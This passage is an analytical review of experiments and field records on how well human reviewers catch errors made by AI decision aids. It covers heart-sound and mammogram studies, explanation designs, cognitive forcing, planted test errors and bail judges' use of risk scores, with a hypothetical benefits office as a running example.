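In medicine, researchers can often count corrections directly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its suggestions were then right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the suggestion before answering. The others recorded their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, a form of cognitive forcing.

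The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so 58 per cent is also their catch rate for that block. Answering before seeing the suggestion did not help. In the last block, physicians who did so were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once. The unaided first answers had not become significantly less accurate, so the drop came from physicians abandoning correct answers when they saw a wrong suggestion. Holbrook's participants also gave up answers they had already committed to.

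In the last block, the AI was wrong on every yes-or-no question, so physicians who noticed could have scored perfectly by reversing its suggestions. But only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves first.

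The first block gives a rough estimate of how often physicians wrongly overrode the AI, which made nine right suggestions and one wrong one. The physicians were 81 per cent accurate, so they rejected about 21 per cent of the right suggestions if they always caught the wrong one, and about 10 per cent if they never did. Both figures are far above the 2 per cent assumed for the caseworker in the earlier examples. A caseworker who overrode 10 per cent of 950 sound proposals would add 95 mistakes while correcting at most 50. Her rate may be lower than 10 per cent, because faint heart murmurs are harder to judge than a dismissal letter, but the aid office should not assume a low figure without measuring it.

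Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. Reliability always fell in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later blocks. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong suggestions. A real system would rarely fail so completely, and might fail in subtler ways that would be harder to notice.

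An earlier breast-screening experiment found an even lower catch rate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and a system in clinical use would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

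A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small study that the review describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent working alone and 39 per cent with the AI. These omission errors matter for any office that reads only flagged files, because people can take the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

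Experience reduced the effect in Dratsch's study, but training may not be enough. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This matches the trolley results and suggests that part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

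Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a failing system, because they can follow its results across many patients. The case of a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports this. Hundreds of US hospitals used the system before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians could not have judged the overall miss rate from the alerts they saw for one patient at a time.

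### Leaving the overseer fewer options

Physicians and recruiters in these experiments could reject any suggestion, but an interface can restrict what the overseer can choose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. In each, the drone had a problem such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it always left the correct action available.

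Participants with a single option chose more accurately and faster than everyone else. Those with two options did no better than those with six, even though guessing between two should succeed more often. This may be because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants had already ruled those out themselves.

In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The ratings hardly differed between two, four and six options, and participants held the drone's developer equally responsible in every group.

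Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But accuracy improved only when no meaningful choice remained, and they ask whether the law should require a human overseer in that situation. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because this would not have saved the drone. Rejecting every action was therefore close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

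The gain in accuracy depended on the AI never removing the right action. If the aid office gave its caseworkers only a button marked "approve refusal", they would be exactly as accurate as the ranking and would repeat its mistake about the mother who lost her job. The experiment could not show whether people with one option would notice such an error, because the AI made none until the last video, when no available action would have worked. People can also feel more responsible than they are. For example, a caseworker with ten plausible-looking buttons might feel fully responsible even though she lacks the information to choose between them.

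### When person and machine together do better

The 2024 meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cited, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and the combination did relatively better in tasks where people created something, such as a text. The comparison with people alone is useful to an office that will keep its caseworkers in any case and wants to know whether the software improves their decisions, but an office deciding whether to keep human review needs to know whether the combination beats the software alone.

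The second test is hard to pass. Suppose a caseworker is right about 70 per cent of files and the system about 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 of every hundred files, with the system right on 27 of those and the caseworker on 7. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 80 per cent of the time. To beat the system alone, she has to pick the correct side in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements. Judging files fairly well is not enough, because she also has to know when the system is wrong. She can learn that for one file from the mother's dismissal letter, but not from a general feeling that the system is harsh.

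Schlicker's physicians, working with an AI, never did better than both the AI alone and physicians alone. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90 per cent of the time. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than physicians had done unaided.

Since the meta-analysis, *Augmentation or erosion?* has collected medical results that vary by type of task. In one trial, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial was small, used an older model and did not investigate why the physicians gained so little.

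Screening trials found clearer benefits. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 55 per cent of patients when software highlighted suspicious growths, compared with 40 per cent without it. Neither trial compared doctors using AI with AI alone, so the results show that AI helped the doctors but not whether the doctors improved on the AI.

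The review offers an untested explanation for the difference. Screening software points to a spot on an image, which a doctor can inspect in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as reaching it. If that is right, the aid office would gain more from a message such as "wage record is from February", which a caseworker can check by phone, than from "low chance of recovery", which the caseworker would have to assess from scratch.

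### Errors of fact and disagreements over values

The experiments cover the two kinds of wrong choice very unevenly.

| Experiment | What was wrong with the machine's choice | What participants could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Its moral advice was arbitrary | Their own moral views |
| Holbrook and colleagues | It identified targets at random | Their memory of the images |
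| Gaudeul and colleagues | It favoured men and Germans | The grades on the screen and a warning |
| Schlicker and colleagues | It misclassified heart sounds | The recordings, as often as they liked |

Only the hiring and lending experiment used a machine that could predict well and still break a rule adopted by an accountable body, in this case European lawmakers. Even that experiment didn't instruct the professionals to apply the rule. The trolley studies asked about values, but nobody had settled which answers were correct. None of these experiments told people what an accountable body wanted, gave them a machine with accurate facts but different priorities, and counted how often they noticed the conflict. We therefore don't know how often people would catch the wrong choice in the retired couple's case, and the rate can't safely be estimated from studies of mammograms.

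Simulated stakes also make the other figures uncertain, and could bias them in either direction. People who know that a wrong refusal could leave a family homeless might read more carefully than participants earning a few dollars, but they might also be more tempted to let the system take the blame. Experimental machines err far more often than most organisations would tolerate, so participants have more reason for suspicion than a reviewer who has seen months of sound proposals. But participants usually could not gather new evidence, which is the caseworker's main advantage over the ranking.

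The aid office could measure how often its own caseworkers catch errors and how often they wrongly override sound proposals by mixing test files into their ordinary work and holding back the resulting letters. Some files would contain an outdated wage record alongside a dismissal letter. Others would contain accurate records of a pensioner couple whom the ranking refuses although the council's written aims would favour them. The rest would contain sound proposals. With a hundred files of each kind, spread over many caseworkers, the office could measure a catch rate of 60 per cent to within about ten points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from 30 per cent, a difference that determined whether reviewing a file with a 5 per cent chance of error was worthwhile in the earlier example.

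## Experiments on explanations and other aids for reviewers

If caseworkers miss most of the wrong proposals in the test files, the obvious thing for the aid office to try is putting an explanation beside each proposal. Explanations can improve decisions in two ways. People may use them to notice when the machine is wrong, which raises the catch rate. Or they may simply find the machine more convincing and accept more of its proposals, right and wrong alike. If the machine is usually right, this added trust can raise overall accuracy even as the catch rate falls. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to compare people who see an explanation with people who see only the machine's answer, and count separately the cases where the machine was wrong. They call accepting wrong answers overreliance.

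### Three early experiments

Several studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI would have done better on its own. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were 51 per cent accurate alone and 75 per cent accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87 per cent accurate. People would have done best by always accepting the AI's answer, so such studies could not show whether explanations improved their judgement.

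Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported the answer or, for the law-school questions, gave a short written argument.

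The AI's answer and confidence figure helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent with the answer and confidence figure, which beat the AI's own score. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88 per cent, and no kind of explanation made a significant difference on any task. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

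The book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised accuracy on them by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could avoid the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and relied on it less.

The team also tried highlighting the best argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and this method does not address the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

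Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely read explanations closely. They thought people form a general impression of a machine's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation strengthens it. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt quick judgements. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

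| What participants had | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate and cut acceptance of the wrong suggestions from 64 to 48 per cent. But people with no AI did much better than either group on the meals that the AI got wrong, and forcing did not change overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, participants under forcing were right on about 67 per cent of the meals that the AI got right, compared with about 72 per cent for those who saw everything at once, so they seem to have rejected some good advice too.

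Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If an aid office let caseworkers vote on which screen to use, they might therefore choose the one on which they catch the fewest mistakes. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered another reason for the disappointing results. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that checking earlier explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. If someone has to read a whole passage to judge an explanation of it, she may as well answer the question herself or trust the AI.

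Across five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers (overreliance). On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the chosen exit. In later experiments, overreliance was lower when explanations were easier to follow (a highlighted path instead of a written list such as "left, up, right") and when correct answers paid more.

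Explanations were unusually likely to help with the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and reviewers needed no expertise to recognise a wall.

### Written explanations of a skin diagnosis

Language models can give a fluent reason for almost any prediction. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had three doctors consider diagnoses with and without such reasons, and the doctors agreed with the diagnoses more often when a reason was given. The researchers also found potential errors in 5 to 30 per cent of the model's outputs, and more agreement is an improvement only when the diagnoses are right.

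*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined right and wrong AI advice separately. Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that Nature Medicine published the work in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole, once with the AI's help and once without. The AI was always right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

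Everyone saw the AI's prediction. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI.

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
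| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each addition made people follow the AI more, and written explanations did so the most. The AI was right ten times out of 12, so written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. However, the overall differences between the four versions could be due to chance. On these averages, if the effects stayed the same size, written explanations would do worse than bare predictions when the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. The AI's accuracy could come close to that figure in an office that sends caseworkers only its most doubtful files.

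The written explanations rarely mentioned signs that were not in the photograph. GPT-4V explained a separate image model's predictions by citing features that fit them. In one case the image model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a layperson who checked the photograph would have found the claim plausible. People also relied on written explanations that dermatologists had rated poor.

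In the second experiment, 153 primary-care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from hundreds of conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent with it. Wrong AI advice barely reduced their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas laypeople use it to form their opinion.

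That conclusion may be too generous to the physicians. They were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI does not lower the score. Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. In Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, researchers describe their study of chest X-rays, in which all groups of physicians, including radiologists, were susceptible to wrong advice, and those with less expertise in X-rays were more susceptible.

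In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reported that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Physicians gained more from the prediction alone (about 26 points) than from the written explanation (about 18), but the difference was not statistically significant. With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, which can help reviewers recognize when they are likely to be wrong and should ask a colleague.

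Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Half answered before seeing it, and half saw it first. After both rounds of answers, the two halves were equally accurate, but a larger share of those who saw the suggestion first were right only when the AI was right. The difference was 19 percentage points among physicians with written explanations and about 8 among laypeople, and the difference among laypeople was not statistically significant.

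Final accuracy did not differ, so the data support only a weaker claim than Columbia DBMI's conclusion that clinicians' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Answering first did not help Schlicker's physicians either. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so their result does not favor answering first over the other two.

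### Warning lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct physicians' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. They gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and put a serious error into three of the recommendations. All the physicians had trained in using language models, for at least ten hours according to the trial's registry entry.

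One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different developers. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in graded the quality of the reasoning. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

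This result is encouraging because the physicians faced planted errors and the researchers assigned the groups at random. But the interval is wide, and the single reasoning score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how many errors physicians caught. They could have scored higher by rejecting more of the errors, trusting the sound recommendations more, or both. Qazi and colleagues also gave the benchmark figure and the light together, so it is unclear which one worked. The benchmark figure might even do harm, as Schlicker and colleagues suspected the advertised accuracy of their own AI did.

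Unlike the confidence figures in earlier experiments, the light comes from other systems. Buçinca and colleagues found that telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure worked no better than an explanation alone. A second system can be unsure where the first is confident, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. In the aid office, a second model that reads the dismissal letter might turn the light red on the mother's refusal. But all three models might rate it reasonable to favour households that can recover, which would turn the light green on the retired couple's refusal.

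### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that systems which recommend an answer and then defend it fit badly with how people decide. Under his alternative, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, and the person chooses which options to explore. A caseworker would see the evidence for and against paying the retired couple, but the system would not recommend refusing them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that this approach takes more effort than following a recommendation and suits experts who have time and must answer for serious decisions.

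*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Each read 20 facts about four strangers, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each stranger earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored each estimate by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the stranger earned more, 0 if not), so lower scores were better. An estimate of 80 per cent for someone who did earn more scored 0.04, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

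People without help averaged 0.200, people with only the AI's estimate 0.173, and people who could open evidence for and against 0.230. Lower scores were better, so the last group did worst, although the differences could be due to chance. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers, and they usually clicked on both within seconds. The AI was hardly better than the participants. About 44 per cent of those working alone beat it, so its help could add little in any form.

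Kornowicz contrasts this with an experiment in which Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high. People who saw evidence for several answers but no recommendation made better decisions and took no longer. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. An aid office that tried evaluative AI should probably show the evidence without making reviewers ask for it.

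People given several options may not weigh them. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article about a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists did best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Planted errors and training

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and use these to decide where to look. The workshops did not measure accuracy, but they suggest that reviewers need experience of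 the AI's typical mistakes, which they rarely get.

An office can supply that experience by planting errors, as with the earlier test files, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors measure the catch rate and may also raise it, because people who regularly find mistakes keep expecting them. The evidence that they raise it is indirect. Bansal's book-review participants, who saw clear blunders and learned the right answer every time, were the ones who used explanations well. Schlicker's physicians mostly failed to notice that the AI was getting worse.

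Frequent planted errors could also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose a caseworker reads 100 real files a day, one of which is wrong, and planted errors raise her catch rate from 30 to 60 per cent. If each mistake does 100 units of harm, the figure invented earlier, she prevents 30 more units of harm a day. But if her rate of wrongful overrides rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent, she also overturns about one more sound decision every two days, which adds about 50 units of harm a day. So the office should also plant sound proposals that look odd, such as refusing a household whose rent is high but paid by a relative, and tell caseworkers when they wrongly overturn one.

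Training is harder to assess because neither the nudge trial nor the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians had an untrained group. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which cognitive forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. The gap between students and physicians in the dermatology study concerns knowledge of skin disease, which a course on AI does not teach. For the aid office, this favours keeping caseworkers in regular contact with ordinary households over adding another seminar on automation bias.

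### When explanations help

These results suggest that an explanation helps reviewers catch more of the machine's errors if it points them to something they can check with much less effort than deciding the case afresh, and if that check would give a different result when the machine is wrong. The explanations for the large mazes met both conditions, because a wrong path hit a wall. The melanoma explanations did not, because ordinary moles can also be irregular. Similarly, the arguments for the law-school questions failed because one of the researchers had written a convincing case for every answer.

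The condition also accounts for the result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), where 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. A similar system, which 116 clinicians tried in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), names the characteristics of melanoma it has detected and outlines them on the image, so a dermatologist can inspect each one quickly. The condition also suggests that more experienced dermatologists should gain more, but the 2024 study found no such relationship.

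Two other results fit this condition poorly. Tracing a highlighted path through a medium-sized maze is easier than solving the maze, but the highlighting did not detectably reduce overreliance, so a modest saving of effort may not be enough. The book-review explanations helped even though the reviews were short enough to read in full, and participants' own ability to spot the mistakes probably explains most of that benefit. The condition is a reasonable guide to design, but none of these experiments varied all its parts together.

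For the mother who lost her job, a dated wage record meets the condition because a reviewer can check with a phone call whether it is still accurate. A fluent paragraph about the household's stable employment would be worse, even though it would look more like an explanation.

### Choices without an answer key

In the trolley experiments, people followed ChatGPT's moral advice about as often without its reasons as with them. The idea that explanations help reviewers catch a choice that applies the wrong values is inferred from experiments on diagnosis, mazes and meals, and there is a particular reason to doubt that inference.

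A wrong diagnosis often conflicts with something in the photograph or the patient, but in the retired couple's case every line of the explanation is true. The caseworker reads that their income is unlikely to rise, checks the pension record, and finds that this is correct. She then trusts the ranking more and approves a refusal that the council would reject. To meet the condition, the screen has to state the priority that decided the case and show the council's written aim beside it, so that she can compare them. The comparison should take little effort and reveal the conflict, but this is still a prediction.

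When the council has not decided what it wants, nobody can calculate a catch rate, but the office can still measure how much the machine sways its caseworkers. For a sample of closely matched households, it could decide at random whether the screen proposes paying or refusing, without sending any letters. If caseworkers' answers follow the random proposal as much with an explanation as without one, the explanation is not helping them judge. Recording a caseworker's own answer before she sees the proposal is useful here even if it does not improve her final decision. It preserves what she thought before the machine influenced her, which the trolley participants could not reliably report afterwards.

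The dermatology study also measured a clearly ethical outcome, the gap in accuracy between patients with light and dark skin. Xu and colleagues had trained their model to perform about equally well on both, and laypeople who used it narrowed their own gap from about 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points. They cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which physicians' gap widened when they used a model that was right only 47 per cent of the time. In these experiments, the quality of the model changed how fairly people decided, without anyone having to notice an unfair suggestion.

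Where the council has stated its aims, the office can test the side-by-side screen. It would give half its caseworkers the usual screen and half the new one, plant files like the retired couple's among their work, and compare the two groups' catch rates and wrongful overrides. If the new screen raised the catch rate from 30 to 60 per cent, about 40 planted files per group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 30 to 45 per cent would take about 160 per group, and more if only a few caseworkers took part, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

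## Records of human review in courts, child protection, targeting and software agents

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the machine's mistakes, so they know which ones a reviewer should have caught. Records of systems in use don't come with a list of the mistakes, but they cover people doing their real jobs, where decisions affect defendants, children and working computer systems. They therefore help show whether reviewers catch as few mistakes at work as they did in the experiments.

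American bail courts keep some of the most detailed records of human review. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and may require a cash deposit, called bail, for release. Many courts give the judge a risk score estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation based on that score. The judge can reject the recommendation.

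It is hard to tell whether someone was right to reject the software's recommendation. If the software recommends jail and the judge releases the man, the court finds out whether he comes back. But if the software recommends release and the judge jails him, nobody finds out whether he would have missed court or been arrested again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Comparing the defendants whom different judges release does not solve it, because a judge who releases only the safest tenth will have an excellent record even if she jails many harmless people.

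### Judges and a risk score in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around the problem using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The software recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode it in 54 per cent of those cases, and in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

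A judge who releases more defendants can see more misconduct than a stricter judge, even if both predict it equally well. So the three economists compared each judge's results with those expected if the software had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated lowest risk. Any remaining difference reflects skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100. The software would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people and 10 whom she jailed. The court knows how the 70 behaved but not how the 10 would have. Other judges' records can help estimate this, because the court rotates judges through shifts and chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their records come close to showing how the whole low-score group behaves. The economists plotted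 the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, drew a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100 per cent release. They repeated this for each cut-off in the score.

An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

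The judges' choices of whom to jail look equally poor. Among released defendants, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. The estimated rate if the judges had released everyone was 14.7 per cent. Since they released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9 per cent for the people they jailed, lower than for those they released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges were not reliably jailing the riskier people.

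The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so an office can't identify good reviewers by counting overrides. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the software considered. The weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to events, becoming much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the skilled judges, but experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results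 in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

These findings depend on the line through the judges' records. If the economists had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the software could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and makes the best and worst assumptions only about the defendants beyond that point. In that version, at least 87 per cent of judges still do worse than the software. The 70 per cent figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

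The study also measures only how well judges predict misconduct. The law in this city lets bail judges consider only that risk, so the economists could treat a wrong prediction as a wrong decision. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims. In Virginia, they have systematically given young defendants more leniency than the risk score would support, in line with a long practice of treating youth as a reason for less blame. A researcher who scored those sentences on reoffending alone would mistake a disagreement about values for factual errors.

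### Randomised trials of a single score

A court can also test a score by showing it to the judge in only some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received the score and its recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

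In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, the software's recommendation made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge did not have it, and in about 24 per cent when the judge did. When the two differed, the software was usually harsher.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that the design also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose the even and odd groups each contain 1,000 defendants (these figures are invented). Because the numbering is arbitrary, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, although nobody knows that number. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 180 offend and 570 do not. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 160 offend and 580 do not. Since the groups started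 out alike, the score has prevented 20 mistaken releases and spared 10 people from bail who would not have offended. The judge made 30 fewer mistakes, and the researchers could calculate this without guessing what any particular person would have done.

In the real data, this calculation showed no significant improvement. The judge made mistaken decisions at about the same rate with the score as without it. The recommendation changed a few of the judge's decisions, but those changes did not improve accuracy.

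Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate exactly how the software would have done alone, because a judge decided every case in the trial. They could calculate limits on how well it would have done, because outcomes are missing only for defendants whom the software would have released and the judge did not. Within those limits, the software alone would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

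Whether that makes the judge the better decision-maker depends on how the county weighs an unnecessary bail order against a wrongful release. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge as long as an unnecessary order counted at least about a third as much as wrongly releasing someone who then committed a violent offence. For missed court dates, an unnecessary order had to count at least 1.6 times as much as wrongly releasing someone who then failed to appear. Below those levels the comparison was inconclusive, and no weighting the researchers tried favoured the software. They describe the results as an illustration of their method because the analysis covers only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

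This doesn't necessarily contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, because the two measure different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the software ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them up, including the point at which the software starts recommending bail. That cut-off reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. A county that finds its software too harsh may only need to move the cut-off, which is a decision about values, rather than replace the software or the judge. Another difference is that the Dane County judge could hear from lawyers, while the mid-Atlantic judges had usually decided before anybody spoke.

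Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a larger trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges worked alone from an online file, with no hearing. The software recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases, judges who had not seen the recommendation required bail 80 per cent of the time, and judges who had seen it did so 72 per cent of the time. Seeing the recommendation made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still rejected it most of the time.

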